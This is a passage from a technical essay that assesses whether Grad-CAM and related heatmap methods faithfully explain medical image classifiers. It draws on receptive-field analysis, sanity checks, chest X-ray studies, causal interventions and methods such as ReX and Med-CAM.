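A correct map would have zero in the strip. The percentages compare norms, which are based on squares, so they are not shares of the total heat. A map with the same value everywhere would get 49 percent, and a map that gets 22.7 percent has about 5 percent of its total squared value in the strip. Grad-CAM therefore mostly highlighted the visible part, but it also highlighted parts of the image that had no effect on the output. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which do not use gradients, gave similar results. All three methods give each feature map a single weight, which causes the error.

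The experiment shows that the error persists after training, but it is weak evidence of how large the error is in ordinary VGG classifiers. The researchers forced the weights to differ as sharply as possible between the top and bottom of the grid, a constraint that normal training doesn't have.

### Which classifiers have the flaw

Most of the chest X-ray classifiers described so far do not have this flaw at the last layer. They are DenseNets and ResNets, which have pooling heads, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same heatmap if the feature maps are taken after the final ReLU. Before that ReLU, the gradient is zero wherever a feature map value is negative, so it again differs from cell to cell.

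Any network that flattens its final grid into one long list, including those with VGG-type heads, has the flaw, because it gives each position its own weights. If a network has hidden layers after a pooling step instead, averaging the gradients still does no harm, because the score depends only on each map's average. But the hidden layers can make the score a nonlinear function of those averages, as in the ReLU example above, and then the heatmap no longer divides the score exactly among positions.

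The flaw can also occur in a DenseNet or ResNet if the user computes the heatmap at an earlier layer to get a finer grid, because the convolutions after that layer can make the gradient vary across each map. HiResCAM has no guarantee there either. If a paper reports only "Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121", readers therefore can't tell whether its heatmaps are exact even for the grid.

### From grid cell to image region

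HiResCAM made a different error in the experiment with the blocked network. It assigned zero to all nine rows that the head could not read, which left 61 percent of the image blank after the heatmap was enlarged. Only 24 percent of the image had no effect on the diagnosis. The rest of the blank area, 37 percent of the image, could still change the diagnosis because convolutions carried information from there up into the five rows the head did read.

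The enlargement caused this error, and it affects every method in the family, with every kind of head. Stretching a 10 by 10 grid over an X-ray assumes that the value in each cell comes from the pixels beneath it. In fact, it comes from the cell's receptive field, the whole area of the input that can affect it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width in pixels for a chain of layers with filter widths $k_l$ and step sizes $s_l$:

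$$r = 1 + \sum_{l} (k_l - 1) \prod_{m<l} s_m$$

Each cell of the final grid can be influenced by a region of the image 212 pixels wide in VGG-16 and 483 in ResNet-50, although neighbouring cells are only 32 pixels apart in both. For DenseNet-121 the calculated width is 2,071 pixels, and the last dense block alone accounts for 1,024 of them. The CheXpert network is a DenseNet-121 and its X-rays are 320 pixels wide, so any pixel can influence any cell. A letter in the corner of the film could therefore contribute to the value of a highlighted cell over the base of the left lung.

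Nearby pixels usually matter much more than distant ones. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains this by counting paths. If four layers each have a filter two cells wide, five neighbouring inputs can reach a given output, by 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths. With more layers, these numbers approach a bell curve centred on the cell. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. The region with real influence, called the effective receptive field, therefore shrinks as a fraction of the full one.

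Luo and colleagues also measured the effective receptive field in a ResNet trained to label street scenes. The full receptive field was 505 pixels wide, while the effective one was about 100 pixels wide before training and almost 150 after. Because the effective field is so much smaller, enlarged heatmaps are usually roughly in the right place. But neighbouring cells in that network were 16 pixels apart, so the effective field still spanned about nine cells. The bell curve is also an average over many inputs, derived for simplified networks, so distant pixels could still have a strong influence on a particular X-ray. Luo and colleagues did not study medical classifiers.

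A heatmap cell's receptive field may not be centred where the overlay places the cell. Based on Araujo and colleagues' figures for ResNet-50, the first cell's receptive field is centred on pixel 2, but standard resizing software treats the cell as centred near pixel 16. The two positions agree for VGG-16.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more general limit on explanation methods that assign a number to each input feature (*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024). Their theorems apply to methods that are both "complete" and "linear", including the popular Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over some baseline inputs, such as black images. It is linear if its numbers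 for a sum of models are the sums of its numbers for each model. For moderately rich classes of models, a user who relies on these numbers to infer how the model behaves may do no better than random guessing.

For example, suppose two models each use a single feature $x$, which is 0 at the baseline and 2 for the patient. Model A outputs $x$. Model B outputs $3x$ up to $x = 1$ and $4 - x$ after that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 2 for the patient, so any complete method must give the feature an attribution of 2 in both, even though a small increase in the patient's $x$ would raise model A's output and lower model B's. "Moderately rich" means, roughly, that the models can bend in this way between the baseline and the patient, as neural networks easily can. The plain gradient distinguishes the two models because it is 1 for A and −1 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining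 the question first and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs to answer it.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* neither defines nor tests Grad-CAM, and its conditions do not fit the method. Grad-CAM has no baseline image, and its values do not add up to a difference between the outputs for two images. The ReLU and the rescaling also make the displayed map nonlinear. The closest fit is the unrectified map for a pooling head. If the feature maps are treated as the input and an all-zero grid as the baseline, this map is complete, because its cells add up to $s_c - b_c$. But the model being explained is then only the head, a weighted sum that is too simple for the theorems to apply. With a longer, nonlinear head, Grad-CAM is generally no longer complete.

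*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. Scoring each feature individually fails for these functions, though scoring groups of features can succeed. Neighbouring pixels of an X-ray are strongly correlated, but this result too concerns attributions to input features, not Grad-CAM's weighted sum of feature maps.

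The theorems do not cover Grad-CAM, but that does not mean it is reliable. The plain gradient's success does not carry over to Grad-CAM either, since in the first example above the Grad-CAM map was brightest at the position where a higher activation would lower the score.

A simpler argument shows that Grad-CAM has a similar limit. At the last convolutional layer, it uses only the feature maps' values for this image and the gradients of the head, neither of which shows how the feature maps would change if the image changed. Two networks could have identical heads and different convolutional layers that produce the same final feature maps for one patient's X-ray. Their scores and heatmaps for that patient would be identical, but if the lung became slightly hazier, the score for oedema could rise in one network and fall in the other. HiResCAM uses the same information, so it cannot distinguish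 the networks either. Running both on the altered X-ray would reveal the difference.

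## Randomisation and repeatability tests: does the map depend on the trained network?

If a heatmap explains a network, replacing the network should change the heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They made a heatmap with a trained network, replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, and made the heatmap again for the same image. The randomised network can no longer recognise anything, so a method that gives much the same heatmap for both networks can't be showing what the trained network learned.

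An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, draws a convincing outline of a bird without using a network. Some published explanation methods produced very similar pictures, which raised the worry that those pictures might not depend on the network either.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo and colleagues ran their main experiment on Inception v3, a CNN trained on everyday photographs. They randomised its weights in 17 steps, from the output back to the first layer. The Grad-CAM map changed as they did this, but the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not, however much of the network was randomised. They also tested Guided Backpropagation on a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, and the maps from the trained and fully random networks were virtually indistinguishable.

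Grad-CAM's result follows from its formula, because the weights of the head enter the map directly. In the earlier worked example, the head had weights of 2 for hazy lung and −1 for clear lung. Suppose that scrambling turns these into −1 and 2. The weighted sum becomes

$$-0.25\,A^1 + 0.5\,A^2 = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

and the red patch jumps from the upper left to the lower right, even though the feature maps are the same as before.

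A second test shuffles the training labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of digits and clothing with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels. On new pictures, these networks did no better than guessing. Grad-CAM passed this test too, and its maps became more disconnected. The medical equivalent would be to train a network on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its heatmaps matched those of a network trained on the real diagnoses, they could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

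Grad-CAM passed less clearly on one of the measures, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two pictures and equals 1 if they are identical. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as the maps of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM enlarges a small grid, so any two of its maps are smooth and tend to look alike locally.

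### Why passing is a low bar

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. The randomisation test checks neither condition. A program that ignored the image and drew a red circle at a position set by the sum of the network's weights would pass the test.

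Grad-CAM uses the image, but it can pass the randomisation tests and still be wrong. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that its maps for their partly blocked network depended on the network's weights but highlighted a strip of the image that could not affect the output. Failing a test is more informative than passing, since a failure can rule a method out for tasks that depend on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues describe the tests as sanity checks, not as a verdict on existing methods.

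### Can the task decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that even when a method fails the randomisation test, the method may not be at fault. For a picture of a handwritten digit, a trained network's map should highlight the digit. A random network still responds to strokes, so its map may highlight the digit too. The two maps would then agree because the picture contains nothing else to highlight.

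They express this as a problem of confounding, in which a common cause links two things and distorts the apparent effect of one on the other. The task determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which images the researchers test. To isolate the effect of the network on the map, one has to compare maps within each task and then average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

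Here $S(x; M_t)$ is the map of image $x$ from a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x; M')$ is the map from a random network. The last factor is the probability that an image like $x$ comes from task $t$. Adebayo and colleagues in effect included only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what a random one responds to. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso counted towards the label. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the random one. In another task, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. The trained network's map of an intact digit differed clearly from the random network's.

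These examples show that Guided Backpropagation can depend on the trained network, which the original test does not rule out. But the method is still not useful on the bone X-ray, because a viewer cannot use the picture to tell a trained network from a random one, whatever the reason for the match. I expect chest X-rays to have the same problem as digits to some extent, since the lungs are in roughly the same place on every film.

 

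The objection mainly makes Grad-CAM's pass less impressive. Yona and Greenfeld tested only Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the score. Both methods passed on the new tasks, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate the existing methods.

### Four tests on chest X-rays

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020; published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2021), Arun, Gaw and colleagues brought the randomisation test to radiology and added three other tests. They used 10,675 X-rays from a collection with outlines of pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and 14,863 from a collection with boxes around possible pneumonia. They tested eight methods on Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 classifiers: Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation,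 the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, smoothed versions of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, and XRAI, which adds up importance over whole regions of the image.

The four criteria were:

- **Localisation:** whether the map matches the marked disease better than the average of all the markings in the training and validation sets.
- **Sensitivity to weights:** whether scrambling the network changes the map at least as much as switching to a different patient does.
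- **Repeatability:** whether two separately trained copies of Inception v3 give similar maps, with an SSIM above 0.5.
- **Reproducibility:** whether Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 give similar maps, by the same standard.

Grad-CAM's results were:

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation (AUROC): Grad-CAM | 0.651 | 0.809 |
| Localisation (AUROC): average marking | 0.730 | 0.886 |
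| Localisation (AUROC): network trained on markings | 0.874 | 0.947 |
| SSIM after scrambling | 0.430 | 0.369 |
| SSIM needed to pass (below) | 0.435 | 0.542 |
| Repeatability above 0.5 | No | Yes |
| Reproducibility above 0.5 | No | Yes |

AUROC is the chance that a random pixel inside the marking is brighter than a random pixel outside it. The average marking is the same for every patient, so it contains no information about the individual X-ray, yet it scored higher than Grad-CAM. Arun and colleagues based their conclusion on a stricter measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which penalises false highlighting more heavily when the disease is small. On that measure, Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the average marking for pneumothorax. For pneumonia, Grad-CAM was the second best of the eight methods but scored below the average marking.

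Grad-CAM passed the scrambling test on both collections, though on pneumothorax the margin was only 0.005, with a standard deviation of 0.106. The cut-off is also easier to meet for a method that gives different patients similar maps. On both collections, the trained network's Grad-CAM maps matched the disease better than the scrambled network's maps did. This result is more persuasive because it shows that training moved the highlighted area towards the disease, whereas the scrambling test shows only that the map changed.

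XRAI, by contrast, was the best of the eight methods at finding disease and the only one to beat the average marking, but it was among the worst at reflecting the network. It failed the scrambling test on both collections. On pneumothorax, its maps still had an SSIM of 0.814 with the originals after every weight had been scrambled. XRAI first divides the X-ray into regions, so much of a map's shape can come from the image alone.

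Some results also differ from those of Adebayo and colleagues. Guided Grad-CAM passed on both collections, and the plain gradient failed on pneumothorax. Guided Backpropagation also passed, but only once the scrambling had reached the first layer. Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, applied the four criteria to X-rays of bones and joints. On these images, XRAI and Grad-CAM passed the sensitivity test, and again no method met all four criteria. Whether a method passes evidently depends on the images, the similarity measure and the cut-off, although Grad-CAM has passed in all three studies.

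### Retrained copies of the same network

In the repeatability test, the two copies of Inception v3 diagnosed pneumothorax about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.889 and 0.907, but the SSIM between their Grad-CAM maps was below 0.5. If a hospital's supplier retrains its software, a doctor could therefore see the highlighted area move even though overall accuracy has barely changed.

Maps from two trained copies of a network can differ even if both are faithful, because the copies can reach similar accuracy by relying on different features, such as the edge of the lung in one and a chest tube in the other. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that different models need not have the same explanation. They also point out that Grad-CAM's final grid had only 10 by 10 cells, so a change in one cell can alter a large part of the enlarged map. Separating these causes would require finding out by other means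 which features each copy used.

For comparison, two networks trained to outline pneumothorax produced outlines with an SSIM of 0.976. That figure probably overstates their agreement, because a pneumothorax covers little of the X-ray and two nearly blank images are very similar. The 0.5 cut-off is simply the midpoint of the scale.

Other studies measure stability without retraining the network. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* compares Grad-CAM++ maps before and after six harmless changes to a skin photograph, including slight blurring and a 15 percent increase in brightness. To score stability, it adds one to the average rank correlation and halves the result, so unrelated maps would score 0.5 rather than zero. The study treats a high score as evidence only of stability, not of correct localisation or of what caused the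 diagnosis.

Changing the explanation method can matter as much as changing the network. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared methods on 20 networks that diagnose glaucoma from photographs of the retina. Grad-CAM's maps correlated poorly with those of the other methods for the same network. The methods measure different things, so the disagreement is not evidence of which is wrong. But a doctor shown only one map would not know that another method highlights a different area.

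### Changing the diagnosis without changing the map

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, kept the network fixed and made subtle changes to the images. They used 191,229 chest X-rays from CheXpert and 7,022 brain MRI images, and tested seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM. They designed some of the altered images to change only the network's prediction and others to change only the heatmap.

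Zhang and colleagues summarise their results as the correlation between how much the prediction changed and how much the map changed, where 1 would mean that the two always change in step. On CheXpert, the highest correlation among the seven methods, which included Grad-CAM, was 0.25 when the alterations targeted the prediction and 0.12 when they targeted the map. The alterations were hard to see. Two radiologists who examined 270 pairs of X-rays identified the altered images less than 44.8 percent of the time.

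They also tested a prototype from a commercial vendor without access to its inner workings. The altered X-rays lowered its AUROC by 8.6 percent but did not affect its heatmaps.

These correlations do not describe everyday X-rays, because Zhang and colleagues searched for images that would break the link between prediction and map. The correlations do show that the link can break without a radiologist noticing. For Grad-CAM, the display may be partly responsible, since the ReLU and the rescaling can hide a change in the evidence. The study's measure of map change, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares distributions with a fixed total, so it also does not detect a uniform weakening of the map.

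Developers can also train a network to produce misleading heatmaps while its diagnoses stay almost the same.

### The cat in the airliner

In an early example from the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, and that of "tiger cat" was $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the dog and the cat. They took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise.

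This behaviour is useful for finding the cat, but it is a weakness in an explanation of the decision, because neither map shows why the network's output was "airliner". Zhang and colleagues count this behaviour as low sensitivity.

The maps need not be wrong about the cat, however. Grad-CAM starts from the class score, which VGG-16 turns into a probability with a softmax:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

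The probabilities were $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$ for "tiger cat" and nearly 1 for "airliner", so the airliner score was about 37 points higher. The alteration could have raised the airliner score and left the cat score unchanged. The "tiger cat" map would then correctly show that the network still had evidence for a cat, but omit the much stronger evidence for an airliner. If the cat score had collapsed instead, rescaling the map could have made any remaining positive evidence look just as red. The paper reports only the probabilities, which are consistent with either explanation.

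Most chest X-ray classifiers give each finding its own sigmoid, so a higher score for another finding does not lower the probability of oedema. That probability drops from 0.82 to 0.01 only if the oedema score falls from 1.54 to about −4.6. The displayed heatmap could look the same even after that change.

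## Association and cause: what interventions show that a heatmap does not

Critics sometimes object that heatmaps show correlation, not causation. Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023), for example, argue in *SUNY* that methods of the Grad-CAM family often neglect the causal question of why a network made its prediction. The objection covers two problems. First, a heatmap may fail to identify what caused the network's output. Second, even if the heatmap identifies the cause correctly, the network learned from associations in its training data, and some of those associations are poor guides to whether a patient has the disease.

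### The chest drain and three levels of question

Pneumothorax is a good example of both problems because its treatment, a chest drain, is visible on the X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then sorted the pneumothoraces in the test set by whether a drain was present, and 80 percent had one.

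The network's AUROC for pneumothorax (the chance that it scores a random X-ray with the label above a random one without it) was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. It therefore did worse on the cases where detection matters more, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal and a treated one is usually harmless.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause into three levels. Association concerns what one observation tells us about another, written $P(y \mid x)$. Intervention concerns what happens when someone sets $x$ to a value, written $P(y \mid do(x))$. A counterfactual concerns a case that has already happened, and what the outcome would have been if $x$ had been different. Each level gives one question about patients and another about the network:

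| Level | Patients | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How many patients with a drain have a pneumothorax? | How often does the network report pneumothorax when there is a drain? |
| Intervention | Does inserting a drain cause a pneumothorax? | Does erasing drains from X-rays change the output? |
| Counterfactual | Would this patient have had a pneumothorax without the drain? | Would the network have reported one on this X-ray without the drain? |

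The answers can differ greatly. Suppose that 5 percent of patients have a pneumothorax, that 80 percent of those have a drain, and that 2 percent of the other patients have a drain for some other reason. The share of patients with a drain who have a pneumothorax is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 0.68$$

compared with about 1 percent of patients without a drain. But if doctors gave out drains by lottery, only 5 percent of the patients who got one would have had a pneumothorax beforehand. And a patient whose doctor inserted a drain to treat a pneumothorax would have had the pneumothorax anyway.

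The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is only an association. Patients with drains may differ in other ways, for example by having had a larger pneumothorax, which is easier to spot. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found a smaller gap on CheXpert, 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) selected test patients so that drains were equally common in men and women, and the network's accuracy then no longer differed significantly between the sexes. That makes it more likely that the network uses the drain, but the study changed only which X-rays were tested. A direct test would erase the drain from each X-ray and run the network again.

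### In what sense a gradient is causal

Grad-CAM takes one image and one network and computes no correlation across patients, so "correlational" is the wrong description of how it works. The network is a known function that anyone with the software can run again on an altered image. Under the test in *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019), an image causes a label if someone could have changed the label by digitally editing the image beforehand. Editing a skin photograph does not change a biopsy result, but it can change a network's output, so the image is a cause of the output.

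Networks are also easier to study than patients at the counterfactual level. Nobody can withhold a drain from a patient who has already had one. But a trained classifier normally has fixed weights and no randomness, so an experimenter can edit a particular X-ray, run the network again and see what the output would have been.

In the theory Pearl developed with Joseph Halpern, an intervention sets a variable to a fixed value, overriding the rule that normally determines it, and the change carries through to everything that depends on that variable. A gradient measures the effect of a very small intervention of this kind. For a network with a pooling head, the unrectified Grad-CAM map also gives the exact effect of a larger intervention, setting all the activations in any one cell of the final grid to zero.

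However, these interventions act inside the network, and a doctor wants to know about the X-ray. Grad-CAM multiplies each activation by an averaged gradient, which estimates the effect of setting that activation to zero. The estimate is accurate only if the gradient is the same at every position and stays constant as the activation falls to zero. Even when exact, it describes the effect of zeroing one cell of a 10 by 10 grid while its neighbours keep their values. Neighbouring cells draw on overlapping parts of the image, so there may be no edit to the X-ray that would produce this change. A red patch over the lung therefore doesn't show how erasing the drain, clearing the fluid or otherwise changing the picture would affect the network's diagnosis.

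### Two lesions when one is enough

The gap between small and large changes is widest when the evidence is redundant. Suppose that an X-ray shows two lesions, which supply evidence $a$ and $b$, and that the score is

$$s = \min(1, a + b)$$

with $a = b = 1$. The sum is 2, well above the cap, so a small change to either lesion leaves the score at 1 and both gradients are zero.

| Lesions in the image | Score |
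|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only the first | 1 |
| Only the second | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Suppose a network scores an image as $\min(1, a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly it detects each of two lesions. If both values are at least 1, removing one lesion leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both multiply the activations by gradients, which are zero here, so their maps are blank even though the two lesions together account for the whole score. A head with one hidden layer can compute this function exactly, because $\min(1, a+b) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$ when neither $a$ nor $b$ is negative. Xuan and colleagues list this effect, called saturation, among the known weaknesses of gradient-weighted maps.

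A pooling head adds up its evidence, so its score can't saturate in the last step. Two lesions can still be redundant if either alone would keep the probability above the cut-off. Grad-CAM would then colour both red, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the diagnosis depended on each of them.

Xuan and colleagues deal with redundancy by measuring necessity and sufficiency separately. If $p$ is the network's probability for the full image, the two measures for a set of features $F$ are

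$$E_N(F) = \frac{p - p_{\text{without } F}}{p} \qquad\qquad E_S(F) = \frac{p_{\text{only } F}}{p}$$

If we treat $s$ in the first example as a probability, the first lesion has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1, and the pair scores 1 on both. To give each lesion its own number, SUNY averages the lesion's contribution over every order in which the features could be removed. This average is called the Shapley value. The first lesion contributes 0 if it is removed first and 1 if it is removed second, so its average is 0.5, and the same is true of the second lesion.

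SUNY applies these formulas to a network's feature maps or filters and draws one heatmap for necessity and another for sufficiency. For a photograph of a gull, the lower wing was necessary and the head was sufficient. To save computation, SUNY calculates the necessity average only for features that appear relatively necessary on their own. Two fully redundant lesions could fail this selection, and SUNY would then give both a necessity of zero.

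### Covering parts of the image

The simplest intervention on an image is occlusion. An experimenter covers a small patch with a plain colour, runs the network, records how far the score falls, and repeats this across the image. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion to test Grad-CAM's faithfulness on 2,510 everyday photographs. They calculated the rank correlation between each method's map and the occlusion results, where 1 would mean that both put the patches in the same order of importance:

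| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP (an earlier class-specific method) | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 |

The researchers concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the existing methods. The comparison supports that ranking, but a correlation of 0.254 is weak. Its square is 0.06, so the order of patches in the heatmap accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in their order when ranked by the effect of covering them.

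Occlusion is also an imperfect standard. In the two-lesion example, covering one lesion at a time never lowers the score, so the occlusion map would match the blank Grad-CAM map even though neither shows the cause of the score.

Deletion and insertion tests use a whole heatmap instead of one patch at a time. A deletion test removes pixels from most to least important according to the heatmap and plots the network's confidence after each removal. If the heatmap marks the evidence the network uses, confidence should fall early, leaving a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first, so a large area is better. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on everyday photographs with a ResNet-50 in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. They divided confidence by its value for the full image, so the area can exceed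 1 if the network is more confident about part of the image than about all of it. Their method, ReX, searches for pixels that are enough to produce a classification, while GradientSHAP uses gradients to score individual pixels.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.006 | 0.407 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.647 | 0.098 |
| ReX | 1.110 | 0.340 |

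GradientSHAP scores four times better than Grad-CAM on the deletion test but much worse on the insertion test. Chockler and colleagues argue that deletion is a poor measure because it assumes that an image contains only one sufficient piece of evidence. In one of their photographs, four separate areas of a starfish were each enough for the network to recognise it. ReX's map of that photograph had a good insertion score, 0.97. Its deletion score was a mediocre 0.32 because the network kept recognising the starfish until most of the four areas had been removed.

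The two-lesion formula gives the same result. Suppose that each lesion covers a tenth of the image and that a perfect heatmap ranks their pixels first. Confidence stays at 1 while the first tenth is deleted, then falls steadily to 0 over the second, so the area under the curve is $0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15$. If the image had only one lesion and the confidence were $a$, an equally perfect heatmap would have an area of 0.05. The deletion score is three times worse with two lesions because the network and the image differ, even though the heatmaps are equally good.

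### Sufficient and complete explanations

ReX begins with a definition of what it is looking for. Let $N(x)$ be the class that network $N$ gives image $x$. Let $x_S$ be the image with only the pixels in set $S$ visible, and $x_{-S}$ the image with only those pixels hidden. The set $S$ is a sufficient explanation if

$$N(x_S) = N(x)$$

and no smaller subset of $S$ has this property. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, also use a stronger notion, the complete explanation, which adds the condition

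$$N(x_{-S}) \neq N(x)$$

so that hiding the pixels changes the diagnosis, and again no smaller subset meets both conditions. In the two-lesion example, each lesion is a sufficient explanation by itself, and neither is complete. The complete explanation is the pair.

Finding an exact explanation would mean testing an impossible number of pixel combinations, so ReX approximates it:

1. It cuts the image at random into four rectangles and runs the network on every combination of visible and hidden rectangles.
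2. It gives each rectangle a degree of responsibility. A rectangle that is enough by itself gets 1, and two rectangles that are enough only together get 0.5 each.
3. It cuts the responsible rectangles into four again, and continues until the pieces are smaller than 10 pixels or all four pieces are equally responsible.
4. It repeats the process from new random cuts, 20 times by default, and averages the results into a ranking of pixels.
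5. It reveals pixels in that order until the network gives the original class.

The final set is always sufficient, because ReX has checked it with the network, but it may contain pixels that the network didn't need. ReX doesn't need the network's weights or gradients, so it also works on commercial software that outputs only a diagnosis. In Chockler and colleagues' tests, ReX took about 6 seconds per photograph. Grad-CAM took about 4 seconds when they extracted a sufficient set from its map in the same way, though computing the map alone is almost instantaneous.

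Chockler and colleagues pasted black patches onto photographs where they did not change the ResNet-50's classification. They then extracted from each method's map a set of pixels sufficient for the classification. About 15 percent of Grad-CAM's set fell on the patches, compared with 3 percent of ReX's. A doctor relying on the Grad-CAM map would have mistaken part of an irrelevant object for evidence.

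Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023), in *MRxaI*, compared the two methods on brain MRI. They used a ResNet-50 that classified slices as "tumour" or "no tumour", and tested the methods on 1,252 slices that it had correctly classified as "tumour". They reduced each method's map to the highest-ranked pixels that were enough for the network to output "tumour", then compared these pixels with a radiologist's outline. The Dice coefficient is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match. The penalised version also accounts for differences in size and the distance between the two regions.

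| | Grad-CAM | ReX |
|---|---|---|
| Dice coefficient | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Penalised Dice coefficient | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Number of separate regions | 9.08 | 1.45 |

ReX did better on all three measures, although the results varied widely between slices. But Blake and colleagues, who include developers of ReX, were measuring plausibility, or agreement with a radiologist, which can conflict with faithfulness on this network. They found that the network treated eyeballs as signs of a tumour. A faithful explanation of such a slice would include the eyeballs and score lower as a result.

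The network still classified 77 percent of the images as showing a tumour when another method masked random parts of the slices. Many sets of pixels are therefore sufficient for that diagnosis, and the set that ReX returns need not be what determined the diagnosis on the full slice. The complete explanation is more informative here because removing its pixels must also change the diagnosis.

Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2026), in *Med-CAM*, look for sufficient evidence by training instead of searching. For each image, they train a small network from scratch to draw a mask $m$, which takes a few seconds. The training rewards a mask for preserving the classifier's diagnosis and internal activations, and for being small, smooth and sharp-edged. It also replaces everything outside the mask with a random background $r$ and rewards the mask if the diagnosis survives:

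$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot r$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. This last step guards against a mask that works only because its surroundings are blank.

When only the region selected by Med-CAM's mask was visible, the classifier's average confidence rose from 85 to 96 percent on breast tissue slides and from 75 to 93 percent on skin photographs. Suhail and colleagues present this as an improvement, but the mask is trained partly to produce high confidence in the original class, so some increase is expected. Arguably, a region that explains a diagnosis made with 75 percent confidence should also produce about 75 percent confidence, and another part of Med-CAM's training objective penalises any difference between the outputs for the full and masked images. A sharply cut mask could also add evidence, for example by giving a blurred mole a crisp border. The comparison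 with Grad-CAM consists of side-by-side pictures, in which the Grad-CAM maps spread onto healthy skin, and does not test how changing that skin affects the diagnosis.

### What to put in place of the hidden pixels

All of these tests depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. Blake and colleagues acknowledge that filling them with zeros or average values has no clinical meaning. Murtaza (2026), in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, likewise objects to explanations that cover a feature with a preset value, because the resulting image is implausible as a scan. On a chest X-ray, the choice of replacement could even reverse the result. Air looks black, so a classifier may respond to a black square at the edge of the lung as it would to the pneumothorax the square was supposed to remove.

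Chockler and colleagues defend masking by arguing that pixels do not cause one another. If someone stands in front of a bus, the pixels showing the rest of the bus stay the same, and the photograph is still a valid input. This is a good answer to the worry that the intervention is ill-defined, because the network does give that output for the masked image. But the output might be different if healthy tissue replaced the lesion, and that is the output a doctor would want to know. Blake and colleagues suggest using a generative model to fill the masked region with realistic healthy tissue.

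### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image takes this idea further. Instead of hiding evidence, the software alters the patient's image until the network changes its diagnosis, and the difference between the two images shows what the network responded to. (The negated-gradient maps that Selvaraju and colleagues called counterfactual do not involve an altered image.)

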